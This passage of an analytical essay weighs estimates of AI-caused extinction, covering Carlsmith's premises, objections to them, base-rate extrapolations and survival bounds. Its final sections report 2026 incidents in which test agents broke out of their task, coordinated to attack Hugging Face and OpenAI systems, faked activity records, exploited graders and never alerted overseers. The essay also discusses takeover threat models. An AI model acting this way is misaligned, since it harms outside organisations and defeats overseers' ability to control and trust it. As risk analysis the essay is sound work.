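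Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about real agents from shuffling rewards. We can imagine swapping the values of a man who helps an old lady across the road so that he prefers to rob her, but this doesn't show that he might easily have turned out that way. His upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes an AI system's, and neither process assigns rewards at random.

The objections do serious damage to the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. They do less to Carlsmith's premise 4, which does not require a wide range of agents to be dangerous. It requires only that some of those in use are. If one independently developed system in 10,000 had catastrophic goals and developers released 1,000 systems, the chance of at least one bad one would be about 9.5%. (Real systems share methods and data, so they are not independent, and a lone bad system would face 999 others.)

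Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so it could still be true. A reader who fully accepts his argument might lower premise 4 from 65% to 5%, which gives an overall risk of 0.4%. Lowering the premise to 0.13% would require a positive reason to think that capable agents won't seek power.

### Training may produce acceptable goals

One reason for thinking AI will not cause extinction could be that developers select systems for good behaviour rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. They train a system for months, discard or retrain versions that behave badly, and sell the ones that behave well. A safe system also does not have to share every human value, as long as it cares enough about people not to disempower them.

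Thorstad similarly argues that misalignment is a matter of degree. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but this is no cause for concern. To cause disaster, a system must either place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment or value something else so strongly that it outweighs everything.

The standard examples of training gone wrong fall well short of that. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. As Thorstad notes, many of these agents were very simple, and a modern language model can explain exactly what they did wrong.

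Thorstad tried this on a well-known thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do the same. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

The test shows that GPT-4o understood what people want, which was never the main worry. Carlsmith expects sophisticated systems to understand what their trainers want whether or not they care about it. An agent that would gain influence by being released has a reason to give good answers until then. Training can also teach the wrong lesson. Penalising a system for lying might teach it to be honest, or it might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Either way, the system would pass any test that catches only those lies.

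The real disagreement is therefore over how far good behaviour in training is evidence of good goals, and it's narrower than it first appears. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking "goes a long way", and he gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%. An optimist might give it 5%, which would bring the overall risk down to 0.6%. To justify a much lower figure, they would need a way to check a system's goals without relying on its behaviour, or extensive experience with systems that had real opportunities to seize power and did not take them.

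Some people cite humans as evidence that generally intelligent agents need not seek power over everyone else, since billions of humans are generally intelligent and hardly any try to conquer the world. But very few have ever had the chance, and some of those who did have it did terrible things.

### People may notice failures and correct them

Weak systems are easier to control than strong ones and worse at judging what they can get away with. If capable agents tend to seek power, people should see clumsy attempts first. Carlsmith calls these warning shots. His examples include AI agents lying to people, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources. AI systems have since done some of these things.

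Societies have sharply limited their use of some technologies before. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, perhaps too little, and that people have largely held back from human cloning for ethical reasons. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted wider use of nuclear weapons than has occurred. A frightening enough AI accident could lead to bans that look politically impossible today.

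He gives several reasons not to rely on this. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. Warning shots may become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts would fail, so a quiet period could mean that the problem has gone or that the systems have become more careful. Some developers will continue despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

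Learning from failed AI takeover attempts can greatly reduce the risk from later ones. Suppose the first serious attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure teaches people enough to halve the chance of the next. Even if the attempts never stop, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 19%. If people learned nothing, the chance would reach 65% after ten attempts. But learning from failures can't bring the total below 10%, because people have no failures to learn from before the first attempt. Someone who expects this learning to make the risk tiny must also believe that the first serious attempt would be very unlikely to succeed.

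### A takeover may fail against a defended world

*The bullseye framework my case against AI doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect that AI attempts to take over will be feeble. People who worry about AI often picture safe goals as a small target that developers will probably miss. The essay adds a second small target, the ability to defeat all of humanity. An AI would have to miss the first target and hit the second to wipe out humanity on purpose. A system that misses both would try to take over and fail, which would warn everyone else.

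An AI would find it hard to conquer the world for several reasons. AI systems will have bugs, like all complex software, and the worst are likely to be in tasks nobody trained them for, such as conquest. Plans that depend on new science need experiments, because thinking can't replace some measurements, and experiments take time and may attract attention. An AI that expects a stronger rival soon might also rebel too early. People control the power stations and can delete a suspicious system with little loss.

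A comment under *The bullseye framework my case against AI doom* argues that conquering the world would take near-best ability in many fields at once, and that hardly any human is near the best in more than one or two. Another commenter replied that the comparison with humans is misleading because general-purpose AI tends to improve in most fields together. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything GPT-3 had not already mastered. So an AI that is excellent at one thing may be much more likely to be excellent at ten than a person who is excellent at one.

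Carlsmith accepts much of the bullseye argument. He points out that outperforming the best individuals is different from outperforming large organisations with good technology, including AI that works as intended. But he thinks a takeover could happen without a single dramatic attack. Many misaligned systems could gain influence separately, partly by selling useful goods and services, until people no longer controlled much of the economy. People might never see a reason to switch them off.

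Much depends on whether the defenders' AI systems are trustworthy. If misalignment is a rare accident, a single misaligned system would face many aligned ones and probably lose. But if a flaw in the standard training method causes misalignment, most of the defenders' systems would have the same flaw. Someone confident that such flaws would be rare could reasonably lower the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 4%, which would make the overall risk about 0.5%.

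### Disempowerment need not mean killing everyone

Premise 5 is about people losing power, which they could survive. In a 2025 report specifically on extinction, the research organisation RAND broadly concluded that killing everyone would be extremely difficult even for a capable AI, though it could not rule this out. People live on remote islands as well as in cities, so some would probably survive most disasters.

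Any estimate of extinction depends heavily on how likely a permanent AI takeover is to kill everyone. Carlsmith's probabilities for his first five premises multiply to a 5.4% chance of such a takeover. If one takeover in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 0.5%, and if one in a hundred did, about 0.05%. The chance of an existential catastrophe would stay at 5.1% in both cases.

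To reduce that figure as well, a sceptic who accepts the first five premises has to attack premise 6 and argue that permanent loss of control might turn out well. One hope is that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to see what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this, arguing that a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Other hopes are harder to dismiss, for instance that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, or might keep enough of their makers' values to treat people decently. Carlsmith gave premise 6 a probability of 95% while admitting that he hadn't thought about it very much. A probability of 50% would be defensible, but it would only roughly halve the overall risk.

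### Does multiplying stages make the answer too low?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith cites him and sets out three ways in which an argument like his own could go wrong. People may be reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so every extra premise lowers the product. When they judge the later premises, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true. The conclusion may also come true even if one of the premises is false.

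The first of these errors is fairly small in an argument with six premises. If each premise warrants 99% and a cautious person assigns it 90%, the product is 53% instead of 94%, an error of less than a factor of two. With twenty premises, the same caution would give 12% instead of 82%.

Failing to update on earlier premises can distort the estimate more. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four premises is 80% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Someone who judges the premises separately gives each 45%, and the product is about 4%. The right answer is half of 0.8<sup>4</sup> plus half of 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 20%. Multiplying the separate judgements gives too low a figure because the premises tend to be true together.

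Carlsmith tried to check for such errors by condensing his argument to three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and knew his earlier answer.

A single vivid story may make catastrophe seem too likely. Each extra detail makes the story easier to picture but can only make it less probable. If a story has eight steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, no step stands out as doubtful, yet the whole story has a 17% chance of coming true. Carlsmith feels some of this doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it.

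A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and dividing it into premises is a good way to correct for this. Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent can also give the wrong answer, and allowing for links between them is a good way to correct that. In these examples, either mistake changes the estimate by a factor of about five or six. An error of that size could move an estimate from 5% to 1% or 25%, but is far too small to move it to 0.01%.

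### From one percent to one in a million

Together, the sceptical reasons can justify a low estimate without any extreme judgements. Someone might give 95% to each of the first two premises because AI is clearly advancing. They might also think that training usually works (20% for premise 3), that people will deal with most problems early (25% for premise 4) and that a takeover would probably fail (10% for premise 5). If they give 90% to premise 6, the product is 0.4%, about the same as the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction.

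Reaching one in a million from there means lowering the product by another factor of about 4,000. Giving each of the six premises a 10% probability would do this, since 0.1<sup>6</sup> is one in a million. But someone who is wrong about one premise is quite likely to be wrong about the others, because the same optimism about AI lies behind several of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this optimism is mistaken, and that each premise would then be 50% likely. That possibility alone adds 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,400, which makes up almost all of the total risk.

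An argument that catastrophe is impossible has the same problem, because it may contain a mistake. If the risk is 5% when the argument is wrong, putting the overall risk at one in a million requires 99.998% confidence in the argument. Most people should not be that confident in a long chain of reasoning about a technology that does not exist yet.

None of these reasons comes close to justifying confidence that the risk is near zero. Slow progress, good training, correction and strong defences are all matters of degree, and each might reasonably reduce the risk by a factor of roughly two to ten. Thorstad's objections remove a reason for a high estimate but give no reason for a tiny one. The difficulty of killing everyone is the most physical reason and so perhaps the most secure, but it mostly applies to extinction rather than to other existential catastrophes.

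A probability of one in a million is easiest to defend for a narrow claim about a short period, such as AI deliberately killing every human within the next year. A system that did so would soon lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips, and nobody could build robots to replace them all in that time. The argument is much weaker for extinction by 2070, or for a takeover that leaves people alive to do the work.

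## Estimates from historical base rates, and how low they can go

Some people arrive at risk estimates far below one in a million by starting from history rather than from arguments about how AI systems would behave. They fit a curve to a record of past disasters, such as the deaths in each year of war, and use it to estimate the probability of disasters of every size, including one that kills everybody. This is called tail extrapolation because very large, rare events lie in the thin end, or tail, of the curve.

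Estimates of extinction risk from past wars depend on how quickly the probability of a war falls as its death toll rises. Suppose that about once in 200 years, war kills 0.3% of humanity in a single year. Killing everyone would take about 333 times as many deaths. Under a power law, the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>. If α is 1, the chance that war kills everyone in a given year is about 1 in 67,000. Under an exponential curve, the chance falls by a fixed factor for each additional share of humanity killed. If that factor is *e* (about 2.7) for every 0.1%, extinction is about 10<sup>433</sup> times less likely than the 0.3% war.

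These two curves would be hard to tell apart using data from real wars. Between 0.03% and 0.3% of humanity, the power law falls tenfold and the exponential curve about fifteenfold. Almost all of the enormous difference between them comes from the range where there are no data.

### Grilo's estimate for war

Vasco Grilo, who publishes risk and cost-effectiveness estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied tail extrapolation to war in *Can a war cause human extinction?* He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists combatant deaths for each year from 1816 to 2014. In the worst year, combatant deaths were 0.15% of the world population. He assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths, so total war deaths that year would be 0.3%.

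Grilo kept only the worst 10% of years, about 20 of them, because a curve that fits ordinary years may describe extreme ones badly. He then had a program fit 111 types of curve to the logarithms of the death rates and rank the curves by how closely they matched a histogram of the data. For each curve, Grilo calculated the chance that one of these worst years would kill everyone, and multiplied it by 10% to get the chance for any year. The median estimate from the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10<sup>-14</sup> a year, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

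The curves fit the data extremely well, but many different curves could, because the histogram has so few bars. Grilo set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points, which gives four or five bars for 20 years of data. A power law gave an annual extinction risk of 0.0122%, close to the 0.0124% implied by the earlier Stephen Clare estimate that Grilo was challenging. A generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible family that includes the power law, gave exactly zero because its best-fitting version ends before deaths reach the whole population.

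Grilo points out that a power law must fail for large enough wars, since it gives some probability to a war that kills more people than exist. He also cites a theorem to support using the generalised Pareto distribution for extreme events. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, replied that the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many wars, and that nobody knows how close the record is to that limit. He said of such estimates that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that his own estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

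Choosing between the mean and the median changes the estimate even more than the choice of curve. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo reports that the mean risk across the same 100 curves is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of extinction through war over a century would be about 12%.

One commenter argued for something close to the mean, because only one curve can be right and the data barely help to identify it. Grilo replied that the mean lets a few high estimates outweigh the low ones, and that medians have done better on the forecasting site Metaculus. He also found that curves with an annual risk of at least 0.0122% imply that a war killing a tenth of humanity in a year would have at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. He thinks this is far too high, while Clare thinks it is high but perhaps not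 ludicrous.

Grilo has a good reason to give the high curves less weight, but by taking the median he gives them almost none. Someone who thinks the power law has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right should put the annual risk at no less than about 10<sup>-7</sup>, nearly two million times his figure of 6.36 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. To keep the power law's contribution below his figure, they would have to be more than 99.9999999% sure that the power law is wrong.

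Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, repeated the analysis with conflicts from 1400 to 2000. A longer record reduces the effect of ordinary variation between years, but most of those years came before nuclear weapons. Clare made a similar objection to the first analysis, arguing that the Second World War was so large partly because technology and globalisation had changed how much damage a war could do, and that they have changed it again since. Grilo answered that better weapons may also deter wars, and that conflict deaths as a share of population show no clear trend over the past 600 years.

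### Why war deaths say little about AI

One commenter asked whether the same method could show that AI is harmless. Cars and factory machines kill a tiny share of humanity each year, and AI is a kind of machine, so extrapolating from those deaths would make extinction by AI look almost impossible. Grilo agreed that putting advanced AI in the same category as cars would be a mistake, and wrote that an annual AI extinction risk as low as his figure for war "would not make sense".

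For AI, Grilo prefers to start from how other species died out. Many did so after meeting a new species they had no chance to adapt to, and advanced AI might resemble such a species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives a starting risk of 10<sup>-6</sup> a year. After considering AI more specifically, he guessed 10<sup>-5</sup> a year for 2025 to 2050, or about 0.03% over the period. This is lower than most of the survey answers but about 160 million times his estimate for war.

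In a forum discussion about the value of preventing extinction, he said he was open to a much lower annual extinction risk of about 10<sup>-8</sup>. He combined this with a 1% chance that extinction would be an existential catastrophe, which gives an annual existential risk of 10<sup>-10</sup>. He chose 1% because he expects that, if humans die out in the next few centuries, they will usually have accepted AI or posthuman descendants as their successors. He later called the figures mainly illustrative. The 10<sup>-8</sup> is a thousand times lower than his guess for AI alone, so it would be wrong to cite it as the result of his historical work.

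Death tolls also miss part of what makes a catastrophe existential. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another of Grilo's posts, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. For example, a war might wreck international cooperation and leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. Death tolls would similarly miss an AI takeover that left most people alive.

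### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Humanity's own survival is also evidence about extinction, and it does not require anyone to choose a curve for death tolls. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes pose a constant risk. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

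P(survival) = e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A less strict test, which rejects rates that would make survival less than 10% likely, puts the annual risk below 1 in 87,000. Applying that test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000.

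Survivorship could bias these limits, since only a species that has survived can look back at its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this and found that it usually changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would probably have done so early, and would see a short history behind them. The limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals.

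Even the lowest of these upper limits allows a natural extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. The true risk could be far lower, but we can't infer that from humanity's survival alone.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they cannot rule out much higher risks from modern sources, and they list artificial general intelligence as a possible future danger. The formula gives only weak limits when the survival record is short. By the 10% test, surviving alongside a new technology for ten years rules out only annual risks above about 21%. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI that outperforms people at everything, so there is no survival record for it.

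ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that human extinction would require events that have either been very improbable historically or have no precedent. A base rate can be useful for a rare event, but an event may lack precedent only because it was not yet possible.

### Having no number is different from having a low one

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

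One way to estimate existential risk from AI is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but the ones available for AI are especially poor. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

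A forecaster could instead estimate the risk from a theory, as scientists can for large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects an asteroid's size to its effects. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record but, as with the superforecasters, success on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Someone could therefore overestimate every tiny risk by a factor of thousands without anybody noticing. Underestimates are easier to punish, since a forecaster who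 gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

This is a good reason to suspect that published estimates are too high, but it does not show by how much. The lack of a reference class also counts against low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 10<sup>-8</sup> needs past cases, a theory or a track record just as much as someone who puts it at 5%, and has none of them either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer a near-zero estimate of their own, but they say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic, which suggests that even an optimistic estimate, in their sense, is something like 0.015%.

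A donor who accepts their argument and enters 0 in a model would be claiming certainty that AI poses no existential risk. To avoid taking a position on the probability, the donor would need to try a wide range of values and see whether the choice of cause changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments, which need to justify restrictions to people who may reasonably disagree. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, who include donors. They still favour government action, through policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

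*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to act on rough and contested probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support them, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A donor is in a similar position, because keeping the money or giving it to another cause is also a choice. Having to choose doesn't make the probabilities more reliable, nor is it a reason to prefer a high estimate to a low one.

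### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose someone nevertheless has an argument that gives a tiny risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

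An argument might put the risk at 10<sup>-10</sup> a year, which adds up to 10<sup>-8</sup> over a century. If you are 99% sure that the argument is sound, and you think the risk over the century is 1% if it isn't, your overall credence should be 0.99 × 10<sup>-8</sup> plus 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is ten thousand times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

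To keep the total at or below 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, with the same 1% fallback, you would have to be about 99.9999% sure of the argument. This means that only about one in a million arguments of similar quality could be wrong. Published research is far less reliable than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers with serious flaws are never retracted.

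Physics has produced similar mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one particle physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The chance of an error somewhere in the physicist's reasoning is far larger than that.

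Correcting a mistake can lower a risk estimate. The safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven put one danger below 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument had not accounted for survivorship, since people could only make it if the Earth had survived. Their corrected estimate was below 10<sup>-12</sup> a year. But before anyone has checked a tiny estimate, uncertainty about it is mostly a reason to raise it, because an estimate of 10<sup>-8</sup> can fall by at most 10<sup>-8</sup> but can rise by much more.

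A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Three independent arguments, each 99% likely to be sound, would all fail only one time in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider relied partly on separate arguments that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones couldn't lose their charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars. The reasons for optimism about AI are much less independent.

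You might also doubt the method. Ord and colleagues consider what follows if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and people should take low estimates at face value. In the example here, the overall credence would then be about 10<sup>-5</sup>, still a thousand times the argument's estimate.

### Where the fallback figure comes from

A sceptic can answer that the 1% fallback has no more support than the number it replaces. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what probability to give catastrophe if a safety argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that you can't use a model to estimate what the risk would be if that model were wrong. Thorstad argues in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that people should support strong and initially implausible claims with extensive argument, rather than simply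 assigning them a probability such as 1% and relying on the high stakes to justify acting on them.

The fallback makes a large difference. The table gives the overall credence when the argument itself yields 1 in 100 million.

| How sure you are of the argument | Risk if it is wrong: 1% | Risk if it is wrong: 0.01% | Risk if it is wrong: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9 million |
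| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 99 million | 1 in 100 million |

For some dangers, the fallback estimate should clearly be tiny. If a proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world contained an error, nobody would start worrying about dropping pencils. Ord and colleagues explain that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause such a disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

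AI is harder to dismiss, because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe and many researchers take them seriously. The fallback should be whatever you would believe if you had never heard the reassuring argument. For someone who trusts the surveys, that might be 1%. Thorstad's objection works against anyone who picks 1% only because it sounds modest, but a sceptic who picks one in a million also needs a reason. Grilo's starting point for AI is the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. If that is the fallback and you are 99% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about one in a million, a hundred times the argument's own figure.

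## What the behaviour of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 adds

Wars and asteroids are poor guides to AI, but by late 2026 there was also a record of what AI agents had done. This record is much better evidence on some of Carlsmith's premises than on others. Anyone can see whether companies are building capable agents, and investigators can check whether those agents stay within their instructions. But nobody has seen an AI system try to take control of humanity, so the record provides little evidence yet about whether an attempt would succeed or how permanent the result would be.

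### How fast capability is growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth after METR's 2026 revision at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

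The best models have become hard to measure. METR (2026) reports that the result of its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR caught the model exploiting bugs in the tests, or using forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In November another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

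The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores this close are mildly reassuring about takeover, unless the rival systems share a flaw.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

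People would have much less time to learn from weak systems if AI began improving AI by itself.

In September METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at the company, or would do so once staff used the new model. Anthropic's system card for the model gives an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which implies that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

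Doubling the pace of progress does not make it self-sustaining. If each improvement in AI makes research 10% faster but the next one takes 20% more work, each improvement takes about 9% longer than the last. METR saw no major obstacle to further gains over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported in late November that nobody had achieved fully autonomous self-improvement.

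Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's chart suggested. Naam argues that tests tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. METR gives a similar warning about its Anthropic estimate. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less, so both findings may be right.

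The capability trend is strong evidence against the view that capable agents are impossible or many decades away, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

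Without human direction, agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages, and many went on to attack company systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents went back to attacking OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

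Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then took part anyway. Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90% joined in. A few agents refused. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did so.

This is direct evidence for the premise that aligned agents are hard to build. The agents understood their instructions. OpenAI's training had taught them to recognise a boundary but had not reliably taught them to respect it.

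The conditions were unusual, however. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had switched off some of its normal safeguards. OpenAI later found that its usual product settings could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Even at that lower rate, a company running millions of agents could see many failures.

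### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but had inferred that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In late July, before this finding, it had looked as if the agents went there to steal answers, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

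Along the way, agents collected passwords, access and computing capacity that might be useful to the group. Thorstad would call this Goal Pursuit, and it is now harder to doubt that training can produce it. The behaviour gives less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the published reasoning shows no plan to rule people, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for others. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that the agents earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing power, so they had no way to keep themselves running independently.

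A worried reader can reply that the argument for risk never depended on AI systems wanting to rule. Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get a pass mark, and a more capable group might go further for an equally trivial reason. The investigation can't settle this, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

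The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the grader rather than people. But people relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

OpenAI's scoring may have encouraged the cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist, and two co-authors noticed that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. If success earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0 and an agent that is caught loses *k* points, cheating has a higher expected score than admitting defeat whenever the chance of escaping detection is above *k* / (1 + *k*). That threshold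 is zero when there is no penalty and 90% when *k* = 9.

This suggests a fix, but it also shows how a small mistake in training can lead to wider misbehaviour. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment.

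None of this shows that AI systems could cause extinction, which would take far more than breaking into servers. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Even that much damage would fall short of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and people could probably recover from it.

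### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission during research or security tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says all three traced the incidents to test environments wrongly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, the model exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems.

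These cases are weaker evidence of misaligned goals than the Hugging Face attack, because a model told to break into a practice network may not be able to tell that its target is real. But they do show that a simple human error can expose real organisations to attack by a capable agent, whatever its goals.

Counts of incidents have grown quickly. In May, METR documented 44 cases across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The two counts use different definitions, and companies had started to search much harder, so comparing the counts does not show how fast incidents grew. The counts also don't give a rate, which would require the number of agent runs. For example, 20,000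 incidents in a billion runs would be a rate of one in 50,000.

People have also blamed AI for failures it did not cause. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security secretary said a contact suspected that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and companies found ordinary causes, such as a software bug and a router installation.

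### How well people corrected the failures

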